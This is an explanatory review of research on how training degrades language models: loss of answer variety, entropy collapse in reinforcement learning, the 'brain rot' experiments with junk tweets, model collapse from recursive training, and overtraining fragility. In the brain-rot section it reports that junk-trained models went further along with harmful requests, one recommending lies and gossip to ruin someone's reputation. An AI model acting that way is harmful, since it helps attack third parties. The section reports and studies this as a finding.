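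To test whether raters prefer typical text, *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Answers to which a base model (one with pretraining only) assigned higher probability still got higher helpfulness ratings, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence that α is positive, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect on a trained model, because the estimate uses probability per word while the formula applies to whole answers. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

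Better reward models would not help much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer includes their bias, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove it. But the same paper finds that loss of variety is not inevitable. Depending on the model and the dataset, fine-tuning on examples left some models more varied than the data they were meant to match.

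A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after its method, which is to ask a model for several answers together with their probabilities. The scores below are averages over the tested models and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers that differ more in meaning.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
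| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking a model for a list of answers with probabilities increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time, but a list without probabilities gave most of that gain, especially for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave about 93% of the valid answers in up to 100 attempts when asked plainly for all of them, and 87% when asked using *Verbalized Sampling*. The model can still produce unusual jokes, but training has made it unlikely to tell them when someone asks for one joke.

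### Do all models give the same answers?

Switching between different companies' models won't restore variety if they lean toward the same typical text. Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. To compare two answers, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

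The meaning of a similarity score of 0.8 depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and those scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But two product descriptions of the same phone case will share a topic and a format however original they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter reference: pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the reported effect comes from answering the same request. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* states that its reference is not a matched baseline.

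The critics' own data still contain a lot of repetition. When 15 recent models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tested, so this figure overstates the general pattern. Neither study collected human answers, and people might often compare time to a river too.

These comparisons also can't show that reward caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and contamination with machine-written text as possible causes. Comparing one model before and after each stage of training gives better evidence that reward plays a role. *Verbalized Sampling* reports such a comparison, in which variety fell after pretraining.

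### Falling entropy

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so raters' tastes play no part. Reinforcement learning can still narrow what a model does. Researchers measure this with entropy, the uncertainty in the model's choice of the next word:

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the possible next words. A model that splits its probability evenly between two words has an entropy of 0.69, and one that splits it 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.056. The quantity exp(H) is the effective number of choices, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

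Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and code, by default without the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800 the models had made over 93% of their gains, so the last two thirds of the training bought very little. Accuracy R followed the curve

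R = −a exp(H) + b,

with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. When the effective number of choices reaches one, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next words, falls because training mostly rewards words the model already favors. If a model gives a word a 90% chance and that word leads to a correct answer, training pushes the chance closer to 100% and entropy falls. Rewarding a word that had a 5% chance makes the probabilities more even and raises entropy, but this is less common because models mostly succeed by doing what they already tend to do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model with less entropy tries fewer new approaches, so it finds fewer new successes, and training keeps reinforcing an ever narrower set of approaches.

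Learning can then stop. Many current methods have the model attempt each problem several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. When the attempts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Low entropy makes such groups more common. It also shifts the remaining error from variance to bias, because a model that nearly always takes the same path makes the same mistake each time.

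Cui and colleagues' curve describes training in which nobody controls entropy. When they limited the updates for the words that lowered entropy most, their 32-billion-weight model's average score rose from 45.8 to 52.2, while their 7-billion-weight model gained only 2 points, according to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software verl. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that accuracy can keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy on most benchmarks. It also finds that the models whose entropy collapsed most gave the least accurate estimates of how likely they were to be right.

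The training method also affects how much entropy a model loses. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why GRPO, one of the methods in Cui and colleagues' experiments, loses entropy while two newer variants tend to preserve it, and finds that the numerical precision of the calculations also has an effect. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) warns that too much entropy makes training unstable. A fall in entropy may just mean that the model has learned which approach works, so *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a fall as a collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has stopped rising. It then returns to the last version saved before the collapse and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

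### Whether longer training keeps helping

Several groups have kept models improving well past the point where Cui and colleagues' runs levelled off. *STARE* (2026), which steers entropy toward a target, reports stable training for thousands of steps on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It also reports scores 4% to 8% higher than competing methods on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Earlier, NVIDIA found that prolonged training could expand the range of problems a small model could solve.

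NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes a 1.5-billion-weight model that had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. Another 134 hours of training at that setting raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. Its score on a set of reasoning puzzles rose from 61.3 to 62.1, then fell back to 61.5. With 512 attempts per problem, the model reached 62.9 in mathematics and 62.8 on the puzzles in 123 hours, and was still improving.

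More attempts might help because a useful approach that turns up in 1% of attempts will appear in about 15% of groups of 16 and more than 99% of groups of 512. The stall therefore came at least partly from the recipe rather than from a limit of the model. However, the differences at equal training time are small. NVIDIA's best results (63.7 in mathematics and 63.4 on the puzzles) took 394 hours, and it reports no run of the old recipe that long.

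Slower progress late in training is also normal. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate to an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Accuracy isn't falling at the flat end of the curve, though the plateau can easily be mistaken for degradation. The ceiling can also change. In the same experiments, a larger model overtook a smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's computing power for reinforcement learning. The experiments used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

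A model's average score can rise during training even as it gets worse at particular problems. Researchers look for these losses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Mostly early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts. It also lost the ability to solve others, and these losses accumulated until overall pass@256 declined.

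*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) had found no consistent loss of this kind, but it allowed at most 10 attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training removes that 1%, pass@10 on the problem drops by just under 10 points, while pass@256 drops by about 92. The two results are therefore compatible. Training helps people who take the model's first answer, but the loss hurts systems that generate many candidate solutions and check them, because, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues, extra attempts are most worthwhile on problems that a model solves only occasionally.

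## Continued training on low-quality or machine-written text

The text a developer trains on can damage a model's weights, just as a badly chosen reward can. Two well-known warnings are that training on social-media posts gives a model "brain rot" and that models trained on the output of earlier models eventually collapse. The evidence for brain rot is a single set of experiments, mostly on small models. The mathematical argument for model collapse is solid, but it depends on developers throwing away their human-written text, which they have little reason to do.

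### The brain-rot experiments

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues continued pretraining four finished chat models on Twitter/X posts. The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper, according to Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026).

The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a post was junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control text for this definition was posts of more than 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. The collection had only 1.22 million tokens of such posts, so the researchers cut the junk to the same amount.

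Under the content definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk or high quality. Conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about holidays counted as junk, while accurate information and careful reasoning counted as high quality. Three human annotators agreed with 76% of the labels.

The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B (8B means 8 billion weights). Xing and colleagues trained versions of each on mixtures with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% junk, going through the text three times. They then fine-tuned each version on 5,000 instructions with answers so that it would behave like an assistant again. The main comparison is between the all-junk and all-control versions, because any further training changes a model somewhat.

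Four kinds of test followed. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren (it has no connection with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI). RULER measures how well a model finds and combines facts in a long text, here 4,096 tokens. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated how far each model went along with them. TRAIT is a personality test that asks what the model would do in everyday situations. For Llama 3 8B and the engagement definition, the scores out of 100 were:

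| Junk in the training text | ARC Challenge, with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

Reasoning and long-context reading got worse as the share of junk text rose, though 20% junk made almost no difference. The largest drop was on a RULER task where the model has to find every variable that holds a given value. Llama scored 86.3 on it after training on control text and 22.4 after training on junk. The safety score got worse too. Texas A&M Stories reports that one model refused to explain how to ruin someone's reputation before the training, but recommended spreading lies and gossip after training on pure junk.

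Junk defined by content did less harm. Llama scored 76.6 in reasoning after training on the control text and 67.7 after training on junk alone, but mixing in 20% control text removed the difference. Its safety risk on AdvBench was 84.4 after junk and 83.8 after control text, so the "high-quality" posts raised the risk almost as much as the junk did.

Training on engagement junk instead of control text lowered the scores of all four models, though the other three generally declined less than Llama. Reasoning scores fell by 14.9, 4.5, 6.7 and 3.9 points (in the order given above), and RULER scores fell by 18.7, 4.3, 20.2 and 0.8. Qwen3, the newest of the four, scored about the same on reasoning after training on 80% junk (90.2) as after training on none (90.3).

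The personality results attracted attention but are the least trustworthy. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk, but training on the control posts, which were merely long and unpopular, produced half that rise. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.3 after control training and 1.1 after junk. Qwen3's score fell from 21.5 to 0.8 with control text and to 2.1 with junk. The alarming score therefore comes from one model, and even fairly harmless training text can move scores on this scale by tens of points in either direction.

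### Thought-skipping

To find out how the reasoning failed, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers on ARC by type of error. They call three of the types "thought-skipping": giving an answer with no reasoning, reasoning without a plan, and announcing a plan but leaving out some of its steps. The other types are faulty logic and factual mistakes.

Most of the junk-trained model's wrong answers contained no reasoning. The share was 84% in the main analysis and 75% in a later one in the appendix, which suggests how rough the classification is. But the share was above 70% in every condition of the main analysis, so junk mostly made an existing failure more common. Only wrong answers were classified, so it is unclear how often the model skipped its reasoning and was still right. Without knowing that, it is hard to say how much skipping reasoning reduced accuracy.

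The junk set held over 40,000 posts, none longer than 30 tokens. A model trained to predict such text learns that writers get to the point at once, which makes it less likely to write out step-by-step reasoning, even when someone asks for it.

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the model without training it. When they had it criticise and rewrite its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but made more mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism, thought-skipping fell to about the original model's rate after six rounds, and many of the answers became correct. This suggests that the damaged model could still reason when prompted well enough. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so some of the recovered accuracy came from its corrections.

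Further training only partly repaired the damage. The researchers fine-tuned the junk-trained Llama on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, helped less. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points short of the original in reasoning, 9 points short on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. Based on the scores in the table, the repairs recovered about 3 of the 20 points lost in reasoning, 14 of 23 on RULER and 10 of 27 on AdvBench.

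Llama also fell short of the original model after training on the control posts, by 5, 4 and 7 points respectively, so the remaining gap due to the junk itself is nearer to 12, 5 and 11 points. The repair data were also modest by the standards of commercial developers, who give a new model far more fine-tuning and add reinforcement learning that directly rewards correct reasoning. Xing and colleagues did not test whether that would close the remaining gap.

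### Could something other than junk explain it?

Post length explains part of the result. The engagement definition combines shortness with popularity, so Xing and colleagues also selected posts by each property alone. The figures below are the changes when Llama trains on the junk end of the scale instead of the control end.

| How the posts were selected | ARC Challenge, with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
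|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Training on posts selected only for being short does nearly as much damage to long-context reading as training on short, popular posts, and more damage to safety. For reasoning, popularity matters more than length. The model sees only the text of a post, not how many people liked it, so popularity must be correlated with something in the wording. Short, popular posts scored about three times as high as the control posts on a measure of negative sentiment, and they contained more anger and more talk about oneself, but nobody has tested which of these properties causes the harm. Repetition is an unlikely cause, since the control posts contained more duplicates than the short, popular ones.

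A change in answer style explains another part of the loss. Llama's score on ARC Challenge fell by 14.9 points when it had to write out its reasoning but by only 4.6 points (from 46.2 to 41.6) when it answered directly. Most of the headline loss therefore depends on what the model writes before it answers. On RULER, the junk-trained version was 51 points behind the control version before fine-tuning on the 5,000 instruction examples and 19 points behind afterwards. Fine-tuning on so few examples could hardly have taught the model to read long texts, so much of the original gap was probably a failure to follow the instructions. But the gap in direct answers on ARC Challenge grew from 5 points to 7 after the same fine-tuning. Some knowledge or skill does seem to have been lost, but this loss is several times smaller than the headline figure.

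The size of the effect also depends heavily on the experimenter's choice of learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At ten times the standard rate, the RULER score fell to 11.6 with junk, but it also fell to 40.3 with the control posts, so training at that rate damaged the model regardless of the text. At a tenth of the standard rate, the scores were 87.6 with junk and 91.9 with control text. A gap of about 4 points at the lowest rate is good evidence that the text itself has an effect, and the effect was already present after a single pass through the posts.

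In the most informative check, Xing and colleagues replaced the tweets used to train Llama with the same number of tokens from C4 in one run and from randomly chosen posts in another.

| Training text | ARC Challenge, with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
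| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Continued training on clean web pages (C4) lowered Llama's reasoning score by 10.6 points, more than half the drop caused by junk, and random posts did no more harm to reasoning than the web pages did. Junk lowered the score by 9.4 points more than C4 did, and by 14.9 points more than the control posts, which did unusually little harm. On RULER, by contrast, C4 did little harm while random posts did most of the harm that junk did, which again suggests that the shortness of the texts is a cause.

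The study gives little reason to worry about large models trained on filtered data. Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on pure junk, and its ARC Challenge score fell from 57.8 to 52.7. But they compared it only with the original model, so some or all of the drop may come from the extra training rather than the junk. The proportion of junk was also extreme. Popular posts made up under 3% of the researchers' own collection, and Llama 8B did as well when trained on one part junk to four parts control text as when trained on no junk. The researchers state that they did not try to imitate pretraining from scratch, where bad posts are diluted in a much larger body of text. Their result applies most directly to a developer who updates a finished model on a narrow stream of new, unfiltered social-media text.

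No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply. On the existing evidence, briefly training small models only on viral posts makes them answer too hastily and read long texts less well, which is a narrower effect than the term "cognitive decline" suggests.

### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse can occur even when the text is fluent and correct. It comes from repeating a cycle in which one model learns from a sample of text and generates a new sample, which the next model learns from.

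Take a collection of 100 documents, one of which is a poem. Suppose that a model trained on the collection reproduces the proportions exactly, so that each document it writes has a 1% chance of being a poem. It writes 100 documents, and these become the whole training set for the next model. The chance that none of them is a poem is 0.99^100, or 37%. If that happens, the next model has never seen a poem and writes none, nor does any model after it. If two poems turn up instead, the next model writes poems 2% of the time. The chance that poems have gone for good rises as follows:

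| Generations of retraining | Chance that no poems remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Poems can disappear through random variation even though no step in this process is biased against them, because a category that reaches zero cannot return. Over many repetitions of the experiment, poems still average 1% of the output in every generation, because in the 16% of cases where they survive ten rounds, they have grown to about 6% of the text. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) proves that a process of this kind ends with a single category making up all the output, and that each category's chance of being the survivor equals its share at the start.

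Larger samples delay collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, for one simple model, the delay is proportional to sample size, so with ten times as much text, collapse takes about ten times as many generations. Real systems may also lose rare cases faster than the example suggests, because chatbots often exclude the least likely words when they write, which consistently favors common cases.

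### From inevitable collapse to avoidable collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They showed the effect in language models and two other kinds of generative model, and reported that training carelessly on machine-written text causes "irreversible defects", with the rare parts of the original data disappearing. In their best-known example, they repeatedly retrained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on its own output. Given a prompt about historical architecture, the model ended up writing about rabbits (ITPro, *What is model collapse and why is it a risk*).

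That work studies a setting that researchers now call "replace", in which each generation learns only from the previous generation's output. Researchers agree that this fails. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves it for bell-shaped data and reports that keeping even 1% of real data changes the result.

The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), points out that new text on the internet normally adds to the old text rather than replacing it. In its experiments, adding each generation's output to the existing data prevented collapse.

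The poems show why. Call the variance in their share after the first sample v. If each generation replaces the last, every round adds roughly another v, and the total grows without limit until the share hits zero or takes over. If each batch of 100 documents joins the pool, the second batch is half of the pool and moves the share only half as far, which adds v/4. The third adds v/9, and the tenth adds v/100. The total is

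v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

which never exceeds 1.64v. The original poem also stays in the pool for ever. Endless retraining therefore leaves the later models only slightly less accurate than the first, though they don't get any better either, because no new information comes in.

On the real internet people keep writing, but nobody can reliably tell their text from a machine's. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for a bell curve whose centre and width the model has to estimate. Each new batch is an unlabelled mixture of real and generated samples. They prove that the estimates approach the truth exactly when the sum, over all batches, of

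(real share of the batch) × (the batch's share of the pool so far)

is infinite. With batches of equal size, the second factor is about 1/t for batch number t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimates converge. The real share can even shrink toward zero, if it does so slowly enough. If it shrinks as fast as 1/t, the sum is finite and some error remains for ever.

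A model that converges eventually can still take too long to be useful. Turgeman and Tirer find that when real samples make up more than half of each batch, the error falls as fast as it would with real data alone. Below half, convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the real share shrinks. Their update rule implies that with a real share r below one half, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as t^(−2r). Halving that error therefore takes 32 times as many rounds with 10% real data, compared with twice as many when most of the data are real. Their experiments with a small image generator followed the same pattern. Finding and removing machine-written text is therefore worthwhile, even if training would in theory eventually converge without it.

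### One data point

In May 2026 the press reported a stronger claim, based on a study by Jangjoo and colleagues published that month in *Physical Review Letters*. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that a single data point from the outside world prevents collapse "in all cases", even when machine-made data vastly outnumber it.

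The paper makes a more limited claim than the announcement. In Jangjoo and colleagues' equations, the model receives one new real data point in every round of retraining, not just one in total. They write that this "may" be enough, depending on the model and on where the outside data come from. For their main example, they prove that the model no longer gets permanently stuck in a state with only one kind of output, but they don't prove that it stays close to the truth.

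This difference matters a great deal for rare cases. Suppose that each training set consists of 99 generated documents and one fresh document by a person. Once poems have disappeared, they can return only when the fresh document is a poem, which takes 100 rounds on average, and they usually die out again within a few rounds. These probabilities imply that poems are missing from about nine training sets in ten. No loss is permanent, so by the paper's standard this model has not collapsed, but someone who asks it for a poem will usually not get one.

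*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, requiring the model to settle within a fixed distance of a stable state. It finds a guarantee for this only when the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. The two results are compatible because their criteria differ. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. The strictest counts any loss of accuracy compared with training on real data alone as collapse, while looser ones require the error to grow catastrophically or rare cases to vanish. Much of the disagreement over whether collapse is inevitable comes from using different definitions.

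Jangjoo and colleagues also found that collapse can be prevented without outside data, either by building in a prior assumption about what the answer should look like or by regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values. Matteo Marsili, a co-author, told Foffano in an article for the physics institute ICTP, also titled *Lost in Retraining*, that many realistic systems already use such methods. In one of the paper's examples, however, the prior assumption alone failed, and only real data prevented collapse.

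It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The theory concerns models with a few adjustable numbers, or models that treat every category separately. A large neural network shares what it learns between related texts, so it may still give some probability to a kind of document that was missing from its latest training set. That should make the permanent loss of such documents less likely. But a network's errors can be systematic, and retraining would then reinforce them in the same direction each time. Researchers at King's College London report similar behaviour in one other class of simple networks, but have yet to test their principles on larger ones.

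No AI system in actual use has yet shown complete collapse, according to Skai.gr's *Τα μοντέλα AI θα αρχίσουν να «κανιβαλίζουν» τον εαυτό τους*, a Greek news report based on Live Science. Training data now certainly include both human and machine text. ITPro cites a 2025 study of 900,000 English web pages by the marketing firm Ahrefs, which classed 2.5% as purely machine-written and 71.7% as a mixture of human and machine text. The exact shares depend on an unreliable kind of detector, but even if they are only roughly right, plenty of new human text is still appearing online, and developers keep the archives from before 2022. The more realistic danger is the loss of rare styles and subjects, which a benchmark built from common questions would not detect.

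Developers also choose which outputs to reuse, a step that none of these models of blind copying includes. Retraining can improve a language model if developers keep only answers that pass a check. But it can spread a habit if they keep answers that a faulty reward scores highly, as probably happened when OpenAI fine-tuned on ChatGPT answers full of goblin references.

### Damage to habits and loss of information

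Brain rot and model collapse damage different things at different speeds. In the tweet experiments, a model got worse at ordinary tasks after training once on 1.22 million tokens, which a person could read in a few weeks. Model collapse develops over generations of models. It removes the rarest material first, so early on a model can answer common questions as well as before while losing a minority dialect or an unusual kind of proof.

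Junk training and collapse also differ in how far they can be repaired. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples closed most of the junk-trained Llama's gap on RULER, so the model had not lost all the abilities that its scores suggested. The remaining deficits may reflect a deeper change in the weights, or repairing them may have required better data. After a collapse, neither prompting nor training on the model's own output can restore a category that every copy has lost, because the information is no longer there.

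Models can recover from collapse once real data enters the training loop, so *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is too pessimistic in calling recovery "nearly impossible". Turgeman and Tirer's condition for convergence depends on the long run, not the first rounds. A process that ran on purely synthetic data for a thousand rounds would still converge if a steady share of real data then resumed, though slowly, because the old synthetic samples stay in the pool. A developer who kept the original text or the earlier weights can fix both problems more quickly by going back to them.

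## Models made fragile by longer pretraining

More pretraining can make a model easier to damage, even when the text is good. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases in which a model pretrained on more text was better before fine-tuning, but worse after it, than a model pretrained on less. They call this catastrophic overtraining. It is a kind of brittleness to small changes in the weights.

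### More text, worse results

The makers of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, published versions of it saved at many points during pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of these versions, trained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more text scored higher on every test.

After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with replies, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens fell behind the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did about 3% worse on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to instructions, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. This put it level with the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

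The size of the effect depended on the task. When the researchers instead trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its answers kept improving with more pretraining, but its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell. They saw no overtraining in 7-billion-weight OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in the OLMo-1B comparison. All the versions came from a single training run in which the learning rate kept falling, so the later versions differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To separate the two effects, they pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and ended every run with a learning rate of zero.

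They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights and measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary web text. The same noise did more harm the longer a model was pretrained. Because the noise was random, the content of fine-tuning data can't explain this harm. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

### How the harm overtakes the gain

Springer and colleagues explain the result by two opposing effects. As pretraining continues, it improves the base model by less and less, and it makes the model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Past some amount of text, the harm from added sensitivity outweighs the gain from extra pretraining.

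Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the harm with a standard approximation for small changes:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts its pretraining text, and sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upward as the weights move in a given direction. In a hypothetical example, sharpness doubles whenever the amount of pretraining text doubles.

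| Pretraining text | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning | Loss after moving the weights half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.00 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| 2 units | 2.90 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| 4 units | 2.84 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| 8 units | 2.81 | 3.13 | 2.89 |

The base model keeps improving as it is pretrained on more text, but the fine-tuned model is best when pretraining uses 2 units of text. If fine-tuning moves the weights half as far, it does a quarter of the harm, so the best amount of pretraining text rises to 4 units.

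The approximation is only rough when the weights change a lot. Springer and colleagues found that it underestimated the harm from large changes, while Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated that harm.

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a proof for a linear network, which is much simpler than a language model and learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise of size γ disturbs that feature and adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. Once the next feature is weaker than 2dγ², learning it raises the noisy network's loss. Language models may not learn in such an orderly way, but the proof shows that overtraining can occur even when pretraining works properly and the late features are real.

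### The fine-tuning learning rate

Springer and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights and found that the distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate. A low rate therefore limits the harm, but it can stop the model from learning the new task properly. Developers try several rates and keep the one that works best on the new task. If that best rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, overtraining never appears.

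Tuning the rate in this way removed the problem in some cases but not in others. Springer and colleagues show results for a 30-million-weight model on six fine-tuning datasets. Even with tuned rates, long pretraining eventually hurt the model's prediction of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the datasets, and its performance on the new task on two. They also tuned the rate for each version of OLMo-1B, so a badly chosen rate alone does not explain the decline after 2.3 trillion tokens.

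But they chose the learning rates only for success on the new task, and a developer who also cares about general ability might choose lower ones. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights at several rates and compared them once they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. The models trained at lower rates had kept more of their general ability. The paper didn't test whether they did equally well on new examples of the task, so it is unclear how much performance on the task a lower rate would sacrifice.

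### Is the amount of text to blame?

Rofin and colleagues attribute most of the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining rather than to the amount of text alone. If a region of weights is too sharp for the current learning rate, training overshoots and leaves it. In the simplest form of training, this keeps sharpness at or below roughly 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the rate lets sharpness double.

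SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, is a good test case because its developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase. When the rate fell, both sensitivity and forgetting (the loss of old abilities in fine-tuning) jumped. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

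*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models pretrained with a learning rate that was lowered in one of the usual ways with models whose rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate models with 1 and 8 billion weights scored 1.7 and 0.8 points, respectively, below the best of the others. After fine-tuning, with the fine-tuning rate chosen separately for each model, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above. In a run with 1 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, the constant-rate model's advantage after fine-tuning was 0.7 points. The differences are small, but they go the same way each time. The models with falling rates also ended up two to three times as sharp as the constant-rate models.

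The learning-rate schedule can't easily explain all of this fragility. In Springer and colleagues' own small models, the learning rate always fell to zero, and the models trained for longer were still more fragile. Watts and colleagues found the same growth in sensitivity in models with 20 to 150 million weights. However, both groups mostly used a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so a model trained on more text also takes more steps at low learning rates.

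### Storing weights at lower precision

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model smaller and often faster. Quantization rounds every weight slightly, so it is another test of how much change a model can tolerate.

Before the work on fine-tuning, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had found that rounding does more harm to models trained on more text. They fitted the increase in loss with

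δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Since a and b came out similar, the harm depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. A larger model can read more text before it becomes equally fragile. Beyond a certain amount, further training made the rounded model worse even as the original improved. The models behind this part of the work were small, with 30 to 220 million weights and at most 26 billion tokens.

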